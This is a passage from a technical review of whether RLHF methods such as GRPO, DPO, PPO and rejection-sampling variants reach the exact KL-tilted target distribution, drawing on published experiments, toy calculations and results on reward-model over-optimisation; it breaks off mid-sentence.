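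The best trained model's pass@1 was at least about 14 points below the filtered model's. The filtered model always passes on any problem the base model can solve, and the base model solved 173 of the 200 within 256 attempts, so the filtered model's pass@1 is at least 86.5%. GRPO without a penalty solved only 162 problems, so it found no proof for at least 11 that the base model had solved. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its pass rate there is probably below about 1.2%, and that alone puts it more than 4 nats from the filtered model in forward KL on that problem.

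The run with β = 0.1 also fell far short of its own target. The tilted distribution at this β would pass about 99% of the time even on a problem the base model solves once in 256 attempts. If the run used GRPO's usual K3 penalty, the formula without the standard deviation still implies at least 87% on every solvable problem, or about 75% over the whole test set. The run reached 60.7%. The comparison is rough because the formula treats a proof as a single output, whereas the code works token by token. Training may also have been too short, and the policy had to generalise to unseen problems. Even so, at this β the optimum of the penalised objective would have much higher precision with no loss of coverage.

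Other results also show that the GRPO policy had become narrow. On one test problem, 16 samples from it were identical. The entropy of the lemmas used in its proofs was 2.60 nats, compared with 4.14 for the base model, though a fairer comparison would be with the filtered model, which excludes failed proofs. The study also found that, on the one problem it examined, proofs from every trained model were highly probable under the base model. This does not rule out a large gap, since the same would be true of a policy that only repeated the base model's most probable proof.

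The paper attributes the loss of diversity to the divergence used to approximate the filtered model, not to the filtered model itself. The results for different values of α support this, because every run had the same target. They don't show whether a high α leads to a worse optimum among the policies the network can represent or to a worse path during training. The paper suggests raising α gradually during a run to distinguish these, but leaves this to future work. In the bigram experiment, the policy collapsed even though it could represent the target exactly, so the path probably matters as well.

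The study's main results are pass rates and diversity scores rather than divergences from the filtered model. Measuring the forward KL would have taken little compute. At a 55.3% pass rate, the 256 proofs drawn from the base model include about 142 correct ones per problem on average, and these are exact samples from the filtered model. Running each trained model over them once would give the probabilities needed.

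### Pass@k and distance from the target

The same pattern appears in earlier work. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. When both get many attempts, base models catch up with trained models and often overtake them. In the Lean experiment, the base model overtook the GRPO-trained model at around 16 attempts.

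The exact target can't have a lower pass@k than the base model, so such a crossover is strong evidence that the policy doesn't match the target exactly. GRPO's distorted strengths can't explain it, since the same limit applies when every prompt has a different β. But pass@k on test problems also depends on generalisation, so it could drop there even if the policy matched its target on the training problems.

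Critics of the pass@k evidence point out that a base model can guess a numerical answer correctly after faulty reasoning, especially with hundreds of attempts. This weakens the claim that training destroys ability, but it doesn't remove the gap between the trained policy and the filtered model. If the checker accepts lucky guesses, the filtered model includes them in proportion to their base probability, so a policy that stops guessing no longer matches it, though that policy may be better. Lean checks every step of a proof, so results on Lean proofs largely avoid this problem.

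Others say reinforcement learning discovers solutions that the base model does not have. If so, the trained model is further from the filtered model, which gives almost no probability to solutions that the base model almost never produces. Pass@k can therefore rise while the gap between the two models grows, and detecting this would require comparing their output probabilities directly.

### Tracking both KL directions during training

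Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both KL directions in a run that had begun to overfit. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, until its score on competition problems peaked. They continued training from that checkpoint with a penalty for moving away from it, weighted by β from 0.001 to 1. (Penalising distance from the original base model instead made performance deteriorate quickly.) Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 prevented both decline and improvement.

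After 100 more steps, a larger β greatly reduced the drift from the checkpoint, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$ much less. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy had dropped solutions the checkpoint could produce.

A large $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$ alone does not prove that correct solutions have disappeared, because a policy can also raise it by eliminating wrong answers. If the checkpoint passes half the time, the exact tilted distribution at β = 0.1 has a drift of 0.69 nats and a $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$ of 4.3 nats, without losing any correct solution. At β = 1, the two values are 0.11 and 0.12. For the exact target, a larger β should therefore shrink $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$ faster than the drift, but the experiment found the opposite. That suggests the policies were not at their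 targets, though 100 steps may have been too few. Measuring the KL on the checkpoint's correct answers alone would show more directly whether solutions had disappeared.

Their remedy adds one correct answer from the checkpoint to every group. They obtain this answer by rejection sampling, so it is a draw from the filtered version of the checkpoint. They also replace the policy in the training objective with a mixture of the policy and the checkpoint. This prevented the decline and allowed further gains, but the method is not designed to reach the filtered distribution, and better scores don't show that it did.

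### Does distribution matching close the gap?

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which adds a term to GRPO's loss. For each group of sampled outputs, the term penalises the squared difference between the policy's shares and target shares proportional to the exponential of reward. They tested DMPO on hard combinatorial problems such as routing, scoring answers by how close they came to good known solutions. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems given as images, against 38.4%. It also gained 2.0% on mathematics.

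DMPO's target leaves out the base model, so it differs from the tilted distribution. It gives two correct answers with the same reward equal probability, even if one is much more likely under the base model. DMPO also compares only outputs sampled from the current policy, so it cannot restore a solution that has stopped appearing, as true forward KL would require.

DMPO doesn't necessarily reach its own target either. To avoid favouring short answers, it computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. Suppose one correct 1,000-token answer is 22,000 times as likely as another of the same length. Their average log-probabilities differ by only 0.01, so DMPO treats the split as 50.25% to 49.75% and has almost nothing to correct. Li and colleagues state that a policy that matches the target perfectly samples in proportion to exponentiated reward, but this holds for the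 length-adjusted scores, not for the probabilities of whole answers. Their results are evidence that the extra term helps the search for good solutions, but they don't show that it closes the gap to an exact distribution.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) imitates the effect of reinforcement learning without training or a checker. It raises the base model's probability of each whole output to a power $k$ and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample approximately from the resulting distribution. It reports single-attempt accuracy close to GRPO's on several benchmarks, and sometimes better, with more variety over repeated attempts.

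The sharpened distribution, proportional to $\pi_0(y)^k$, is a tilted distribution with reward $\log\pi_0(y)$ and strength $\lambda=k-1$. It favours outputs that are already likely under the base model, whether or not they are correct. In the earlier example, two correct answers have probabilities of 15% and 5%. If the other 80% is spread evenly over 80 wrong answers, setting $k=4$ raises validity from 20% to 99.8%, but it also raises the ratio between the correct answers from 3:1 to 81:1. If one wrong answer instead has a probability of 30%, validity falls to 6%.

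On problems where the correct answers are also the most likely ones, a sharpened base model and GRPO without a penalty can have similar accuracy, and both concentrate on the base model's most likely solutions. The filtered model would be at least as accurate while keeping the base model's ratio between correct solutions. Similar benchmark scores don't establish how close a GRPO policy is to the sharpened distribution, and that distance is hard to measure because the Markov chain sampler has its own error.

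## Does DPO come closer to the exact distribution than PPO?

Under ideal conditions, DPO and PPO would both reach the same target distribution. In a test on short film reviews, DPO gained more reward than PPO for the same drift from the starting model. On dialogue and programming tasks, carefully tuned PPO scored higher than DPO, but those scores don't measure how close either policy came to the target.

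### What DPO needs to reach the target

Take two outputs for one prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. For this pair, DPO's loss depends on the policy only through

$$h=\beta\log\frac{q(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}.$$

Averaged over people's answers, the loss is $-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(h))$, where $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$. It is lowest when $\sigma(h)=p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $p=\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, so the best $h$ is the difference in rewards, and $r(y)-\beta\log(q(y)/\pi_0(y))$ is then equal for both outputs. If a chain of comparisons links every output to every other, it is equal for all of them, and the policy is the tilted distribution.

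In the poem example at β = 1, people prefer "It has promise." to "It needs work." 73% of the time, and "It is a masterpiece." to "It has promise." also 73% of the time. With enough labels, these two comparisons determine the ratios between the three answers' probabilities in the tilted distribution, which are 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, even if nobody compares "It needs work." with "It is a masterpiece."

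This argument holds only if each pair has several labels or the network averages over similar pairs. With a single label, the observed preference is 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, whatever β is. Even with three labels per pair, all three agree 41% of the time when the true preference is 73%.

DPO also needs preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, DPO's minimiser is the base model. If the data leave out the pair of C and A, the minimiser at β = 0.1 multiplies the base model's odds of A against C by about 3,300, even though 60% of people prefer C to A.

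The Bradley–Terry model assumes that adding an option does not change the relative odds of the others. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences over text break this assumption because two texts can be near-duplicates. They say the flaw is not pronounced with the usual pairwise comparisons, but it can reverse the learned reward when people choose from longer lists. Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers, and everyone chooses between one short answer and three detailed ones. The short answer gets 30% of the choices and each detailed one gets about 23%, so the short one earns the highest reward. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the short answer's odds relative to each detailed answer by about 12. Pairwise data from the same people would divide those odds by about 4,800.

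Finally, the network must be able to represent the target. If it can't, the two methods can have different optimal policies, because the KL-penalised objective is highest for the available policy with the smallest reverse KL to the target, while the DPO loss is lowest for the one that best predicts the labels in its dataset.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the tilted distribution minimises DPO's loss on every pair separately, so it also minimises the average loss, wherever the pairs come from. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, claim that DPO's target differs from the tilted distribution because DPO trains on pairs from a fixed dataset. They show that DPO's loss differs from a similar loss on pairs drawn from the current policy, but different losses can have the same minimiser. The source of the pairs does matter when there are too few labels, the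 network can't represent the target, or preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry.

Drawing pairs from the policy also has a weakness, because a policy that always gives the same answer produces only identical pairs, and the loss on those pairs is as low as it would be for the exact target.

### When the data leave out an output

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which DPO moves probability to an output missing from the data. The base model gives two outputs a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. In the data's only comparison, the first output beats the second. If the policy gives these two outputs probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$. A policy that produces the first output 10% of the time and the third 90% therefore minimises the loss. The optimum of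 PPO's objective can't include the third output, because tilting multiplies each output's base probability, and the third output's is zero.

Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that DPO has solutions that perfect reinforcement learning on a learned reward model does not have. The proof depends on the base model giving an output zero probability. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the base model gives every output some probability, as ordinary language models do. In that case, any policy $q$ that minimises DPO's loss is also the exact tilted distribution for the reward $\beta\log(q/\pi_0)$, which fits the preference data as well as any other reward. Both methods then have the same possible solutions, but they differ in which one they find when several fit the data equally well.

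The poem example shows how wide that choice can be. Suppose the data never include "It is a masterpiece." At β = 1, the loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the other two answers but doesn't constrain the probability of the third. A policy that gives the third answer 1% is 0.37 nats from the target in reverse KL, and one that gives it 90% is 0.68 nats away. Both have the same DPO loss as the target.

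A reward model also has to extrapolate to the missing, flattering answer. That answer's true reward is 2, which gives it a probability of 34% under the exact optimum. If the reward model assigns it a reward of 0, the probability falls to 7%, and if it assigns 4, the probability rises to 79%. But PPO samples the answer during training, so the KL penalty acts on it directly.

If each answer has its own adjustable score, DPO never changes the score of an answer that is missing from the data. In the poem example, training from the base model would leave "It is a masterpiece." at 10.4%, almost its base probability and 0.15 nats from the target. Gradient descent would therefore not find an extreme solution like the one in Xu and colleagues' example in this simple case, although such a solution is possible. In a real network, all answers share parameters, so an update on two of them can raise or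 lower the probability of a third.

Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. They chose the correct response for each prompt by hand and built preference data that covered only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response that was missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the policy that PPO trained on it gave them low probability. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which limits how much the probability of an overrated response can rise. However, the exact optimum still raises the probability of every response whose learned reward is above $\beta\log Z$. With only eight responses, one could compute that optimum and check how much of PPO's advantage comes from the objective.

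### DPO and PPO on a reward–KL plot

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on a task where they knew the true reward, which came from a sentiment classifier. The base model, GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on film reviews, continued openings of two to eight tokens. To create preference data, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to choose the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. PPO used a reward model trained on these pairs, while a version called PPO-GT used the classifier's scores directly.

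The experiment had 22 runs. DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. PPO used target drifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and the remaining runs tested simpler methods. Rafailov and colleagues measured the mean true reward and the drift on test prompts every 100 steps until convergence. DPO had a higher reward than all the other methods, including PPO-GT, at every level of drift.

The plot ranks the methods but doesn't give their distances from the optimum, because it omits the exact frontier. It still sets a minimum for PPO's distance. Horizontal distance to the exact frontier is a reverse KL, and no policy can lie to the left of the frontier, so PPO's distance is at least the horizontal gap between the PPO and DPO curves. For example, if DPO reached a certain mean reward with 4 nats of drift and PPO needed 10, PPO would be at least 6 nats from the tilted distribution with that mean reward, and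 DPO would be between 0 and 4 nats from it.

DPO came closer than PPO even though its data did not meet the conditions for reaching the target. The classifier's labels always favoured the continuation with the higher score, whereas Bradley–Terry labels would sometimes favour the other one. With consistent labels, DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy separates each pair further, so β does not determine the strength of the tilt. The labels also don't show how much better one continuation is.

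PPO-GT used the full scores, and the optimum of its objective is a tilted distribution. DPO reached a better trade-off with the same kind of network, so such a network can represent a better policy than the one PPO-GT found. The gap between DPO and PPO-GT must therefore come from PPO's training, not from the reward or the limits of the network.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest one reason PPO is unstable. At the exact target, the penalised reward of every output equals $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.44 in the poem example at β = 0.25. Unless the algorithm subtracts this amount, it pushes up the probability of each sampled output in proportion to $\beta\log Z$, and these pushes cancel only on average. PPO has to learn how much to subtract, whereas $\log Z$ drops out of DPO's loss.

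Another possible reason is poor tuning. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, PPO with batches of 64 solved 18.0% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark within five attempts, compared with 38.6% before PPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation in the sentiment experiment, where Rafailov and colleagues' own version of PPO-GT already used normalised rewards and batches of 1,024. But that experiment still compared DPO only with particular implementations of PPO, on one easy task.

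### PPO's lead on larger tasks

Xu and colleagues found the opposite ranking with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. They also tested iterative DPO, which generates new answers from the model, labels them with a reward model or test cases, and trains again. The table gives some of the results. For CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the model generates 1,000 programs per problem and submits up to ten that pass the public tests.

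| Task and measure | Before training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety data, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

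The programming results are strong evidence that DPO did not reach its target distribution. With a pass/fail reward, tilting can never lower the pass rate on any problem, yet DPO reduced it from 15.2% to zero on CodeContests and produced many meaningless fragments of code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not programs the model had written. These are test problems, so the policy also had to generalise, but failure to do so would hardly explain such a large fall on its own. By the same reasoning, PPO with small batches did not reach its target distribution on APPS.

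PPO's higher scores are weaker evidence that it was close to its own target. In the best PPO runs, Xu and colleagues gradually moved the reference model towards the current policy instead of keeping it fixed at the base model, which raised the APPS result from 42.3% to 44.4%. This weakens the penalty as training goes on, and the original tilted distribution is no longer the optimum.

Iterative DPO has a similar problem, because each round uses the previous round's policy as the new reference. If every round reached its optimum for the same reward, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

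$$q_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Four rounds would therefore tilt the base model four times as strongly as the nominal β implies. The improvement over ordinary DPO may come partly from this stronger tilt and partly from training on the model's own answers.

The safety experiments do show that the source of the data matters. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the preference dataset before applying DPO, the rate rose to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers less helpful.

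Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO slightly ahead on another common task, summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both figures are for temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, so they compare one output per prompt rather than the policies' distributions. At high temperatures, the quality of PPO's summaries could fall to that of its base model, while DPO's declined much less.

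### Drawing training pairs from the target

If the source of the pairs matters, one remedy is to draw them from the tilted distribution itself. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) propose a way to do this, called RSO, in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. RSO trains a reward model on human preferences, draws 64 responses per prompt from the base model, and keeps eight by rejection sampling. The reward model then labels pairs of the kept responses, and the policy trains on them with DPO's loss or a similar one.

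The kept responses are only approximate samples from the target. The sampler uses the highest reward among the remaining candidates in place of the true maximum, and it never keeps the same candidate twice. Because it keeps eight out of 64 candidates, no response can become more than eight times as likely as it was in the original draws. The distribution of kept responses is therefore at most $\log 8\approx2.1$ nats from the distribution of those draws, however strong the intended tilt is. The draws use a temperature of 0.7 and only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so they do not follow the base model exactly.

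Liu and colleagues also set β = 0.5 for sampling but 0.05 for the corresponding parameter in the loss. Even with perfect Bradley–Terry labels, the loss would therefore lead to a policy tilted ten times as strongly as the distribution that supplied the pairs. They chose both values because these gave the highest win rates, not because they brought the policy closest to a known target.

The table compares the sources of training pairs for a 770-million-parameter policy trained with DPO's loss. The gold reward column gives the share of responses that a separate, larger reward model preferred to the reference response. For the human column, raters chose the best of three responses, and the shares do not add to 100% because some votes had no clear winner.

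| Source of pairs | Summaries, gold reward | Summaries, human choice | Dialogue, gold reward | Dialogue, human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference dataset (ordinary DPO) | 76.1% | 21% | 36.1% | 15% |
| Base model, labelled by the reward model | 78.1% | 10% | 58.7% | 22% |
| RSO, labelled by the reward model | 82.2% | 48% | 59.2% | 31% |

RSO came first on every measure, but rejection sampling explains only part of the gain. In dialogue, most of the improvement in gold reward came from replacing the human dataset with the base model's responses, labelled by the reward model. Rejection sampling then added only half a percentage point, though human raters saw a larger difference. For summaries, rejection sampling accounted for most of the improvement.

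Liu and colleagues also tested whether RSO's benefit came only from drawing more responses. An automatic judge preferred RSO's summaries to the references 71.9% of the time, compared with 68.8% after training on pairs from all 64 responses. Rejection sampling seems to help, but win rates can rise just because the tilt is stronger. To show that RSO reduces the distance to the target, an experimenter would have to compare policies at equal drift or measure the KL directly.

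### Q-learning and PPO on the same plot

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compare PPO with another algorithm that trains on the policy's own samples. Q-learning estimates the value of each possible next action, which here means each next token. Their method, KLQ, builds this estimate from the policy itself:

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}+V(s),$$

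where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, and $V$ is a learned value. (Brown and colleagues write τ for β.) KLQ adjusts $q$ and $V$ together so that $Q$ matches the penalised reward that follows each token. It uses the same relation between rewards and policies as DPO, but for single tokens instead of whole answers.

At the exact optimum, the value before the first token is $\beta\log Z$. A converged run would therefore give an estimate of $\log Z$, and hence of the reverse KL, but the error in the learned value is unknown.

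Brown and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models on summaries and dialogue, with 75,000 samples per run, and varied the strength of the KL penalty. The reward–KL curves for KLQ and PPO nearly coincided on both tasks, and they attribute most of the differences to noise. In places, reward fell as KL increased, which never happens on the exact frontier, so at least some of the policies must have been away from it. The similarity of the curves doesn't show how far either method was from the optimum. They used settings that earlier work had tuned for PPO, so KLQ might improve with its own tuning.

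Policies at the same point on the plot can still differ. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated KLQ's answers above PPO's at every penalty strength tested. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, and even the 80% confidence intervals were wide, so KLQ's advantage is uncertain.

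## Does stopping training early bring the policy closer?

Developers often stop training before it converges, to save compute or because the outputs have started to get worse. If the objective includes a KL penalty, this usually leaves the policy short of its target distribution. Without a penalty, stopping early limits the drift from the base model, and for one idealised algorithm the stopped policy is exactly a tilted distribution. Ordinary gradient ascent follows a different path and can move further from every tilted distribution the longer it runs.

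### Stopping a run that has a KL penalty

With exact gradients and small enough steps, gradient ascent on the penalised objective raises $J(q)$ throughout the run. The reverse KL to the target equals the gap between $J(q)$ and its maximum, divided by β, so it falls as $J(q)$ rises. Under these conditions, stopping early can only leave the policy further from $\pi^*$.

A policy stopped early may still be a tilted distribution, but for a different β. In the poem example, suppose a run aims for β = 0.25 but stops at the tilted distribution for β = 1. The stopped policy is 1.79 nats from the target, compared with 3.75 nats for the base model. But its distance to the reward–KL frontier is zero, and that distance matters more for the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

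An earlier checkpoint can be closer to the target than the final one if noisy gradients destabilise the run, or if the algorithm's optimum differs from the target. For a prompt that the base model passes 20% of the time, the tilted distribution at β = 1 has a pass rate of 40%, but GRPO with its usual penalty settles at 67%. If training preserves the relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones, the policy reaches 40% on the way, and stopping there would match the nominal target exactly.

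### When early stopping gives a tilted distribution

Take a table of outputs in which each output has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Without a penalty, ordinary gradient ascent on the mean reward changes the logit of $y$ at the rate $q(y)\,(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_q[r])$. Natural-gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, not by how much it changes the logits. This removes the factor $q(y)$, and the log-probabilities follow

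$$\frac{d}{dt}\log q_t(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[r].$$

The last term is the same for every output, so it only keeps the probabilities adding to one. Integrating from $q_0=\pi_0$ gives

$$q_t(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{t\,r(y')}}.$$

After training for time $t$, the policy is therefore the tilted distribution with $\lambda = t$, or equivalently $\beta = 1/t$, so stopping sooner gives a weaker tilt. Adding a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ to the objective changes only how fast the tilt grows. Its strength at time $t$ becomes $\lambda_t=(1-e^{-\beta t})/\beta$, which rises from zero towards $1/\beta$, and the policy stays on the frontier throughout.

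Ordinary gradient ascent keeps the factor $q(y)$, so it favours outputs that are already common. Suppose the base model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the mean reward is 0.8. Tilting keeps the two good outputs at a ratio of 3:1. The ordinary gradient initially raises their logits by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per unit of time, so the ratio grows from the start. The table shows the rest of this path.

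| Validity | Ratio of good outputs, tilted | Ratio, ordinary gradient | Drift, ordinary gradient (nats) | Distance to the frontier (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (base model) | 3:1 | 3:1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 3:1 | 3.9:1 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 99% | 3:1 | 10.4:1 | 0.267 | 0.086 |
| 100% (limit) | 3:1 | Only the first output remains | 0.511 | 0.288 |

Here early stopping keeps the policy closer to the frontier, because the distortion builds up during training. About an eighth of the drift is wasted on changing the ratio between good outputs at 90% validity, compared with more than half in the limit. But the distortion isn't always small early in training. In the earlier example with base probabilities of 15%, 5% and 80%, the ratio had already reached 12:1 at 90% validity, putting the policy about 0.09 nats from the frontier.

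Like natural-gradient ascent, PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. If each round exactly maximised the mean reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy, it would multiply each output's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and renormalise. After $k$ rounds, the policy would be the base model tilted with strength $k\eta$. Real PPO instead takes a few noisy steps per round on sampled outputs, and its network shares parameters across outputs, so this calculation explains why a stopped PPO run might resemble a tilted distribution but doesn't show that it will.

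### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's comparison

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on early stopping. It studied how true quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

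The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised each proxy with best-of-n sampling or with PPO, in most cases without a KL penalty. The gold score first rose and then fell as the drift increased. Writing $d$ for the square root of the drift, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a_1-b_1 d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a_2-b_2\log d),$$

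where the constants depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a_1/(2b_1)$ and the PPO curve at $d=e^{a_2/b_2-1}$. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the model gave "A sponge" at $n=10$. At $n=100$, the proxy preferred an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a negative gold score.

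Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The larger policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same drift.

PPO used far more drift than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. As in the comparison with DPO, this extra drift is a lower limit on PPO's distance to the frontier. The limit still holds because the formula that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n's drift can only overstate it. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of drift, so drift alone is a poor measure of how hard a method has optimised the reward. PPO still peaked at a somewhat higher gold score in that plot.

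The proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift. Exact tilting gives a curve of the same shape if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, because the frontier is then $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ above the base model's mean reward at drift $D$. But a policy's curve can have this shape and still be far from the frontier. If it rises half as steeply, exact tilting would reach the same reward with a quarter of the drift.

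Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the run settle at a lower drift, so they called its effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping". But at the same drift, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

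At equal drift, a policy with a higher proxy reward has a smaller reverse KL to the exact optimum for the proxy. The proxy scores therefore show that the penalty brought the policy closer to that optimum than early stopping did, although it didn't raise the gold reward. We don't know how much closer it came, because nobody computed the exact frontier for these models. If the tilted distribution with the same drift had β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 in proxy reward would correspond to a difference of one nat in reverse KL.

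Hubinger and colleagues also note that the conditioning hypothesis concerns how a model generalises, not how much reward it gets, and that the difference in proxy reward implies the KL penalty produces a different policy. They still think it most likely matters little whether the KL regularisation is explicit or comes from early stopping and PPO's limited steps, but they doubt that the proof of convergence to Bayesian inference carries over to these implicit forms. The natural-gradient calculation gives an idealised case where it does carry over, while ordinary gradient ascent supports their doubt.

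In a footnote, Gao and colleagues go further and treat runs stopped at a given drift as equivalent, in their setting, to runs with a KL penalty. They therefore apply the Bayesian interpretation to the stopped runs too. Their gold scores support this equivalence, but their proxy scores contradict it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. With a single noisy proxy, a penalty of β = 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but considerably lowered the final gold score. With a cautious combination of five proxies, such as the lowest of their scores, a penalty of only 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of performance.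 This agrees with the earlier finding that a penalty can prevent the late decline, but the experiment doesn't test whether a stopped run and a penalised run end at the same policy.

### How the choice of checkpoint distorts comparisons

Coste and colleagues compared methods mainly by their gold score at the end of training, after 3,000 PPO steps for most models. A run without a penalty may be well past its peak by then, so part of an ensemble's final advantage over a single proxy may disappear if the single-proxy run stops at its best checkpoint. But developers can't measure the gold reward at every step in real training, so the final score is a fair measure of how a method performs when nobody knows when to stop.

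Picking the best checkpoint introduces a different bias. Suppose an experimenter evaluates 30 equally good checkpoints, and each measured score has an independent error with standard deviation 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.10 too high on average. A method tested at 30 checkpoints therefore has an unfair advantage over one tested only at the end, unless the experimenter measures the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

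Comparing runs after equal numbers of steps is no more reliable. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, drift grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the drift. Two algorithms that progress at slightly different speeds can therefore end up far apart on a reward–KL plot. Coste and colleagues had to double the number of steps for their largest proxy reward models because those runs progressed more slowly.

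Equal drift is a better basis for comparison, but a run can reach the same level of drift twice. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews using PPO with a KL penalty. With ordinary PPO, the policy first drifted too far and then came back as it converged, tracing a hook on the reward–KL plot. Some training code stops a run as soon as it exceeds a drift limit. Chan and colleagues point out that this rule could end such a run before the policy returns to a lower drift.

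Suppose that in a run with β = 0.2, drift rises past 5 nats when the mean reward is 3, and later falls back to 5 nats when the mean reward is 4. Because the drift is the same at both points, the reverse KL to the target is lower at the second by the difference in reward divided by β, which is 5 nats. An experimenter who used the first point would greatly underestimate how close PPO eventually gets to its target.

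Chan and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that spreads each output's reward over its tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention to each token. The total reward for an output stays the same, so the exact optimum does too. This version achieved more reward than ordinary PPO at almost every level of drift. The ordinary PPO checkpoints at those levels were therefore short of the frontier, at least partly because of optimisation.

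For a comparison with the exact distribution, the best record is therefore the whole path, with the drift and mean reward of every checkpoint.

### Is a closer policy better when the reward is wrong?

The exact tilted distribution can over-optimise a proxy too. If $g$ is the gold reward and $r$ the proxy, the mean gold reward changes with the strength of the tilt at the rate

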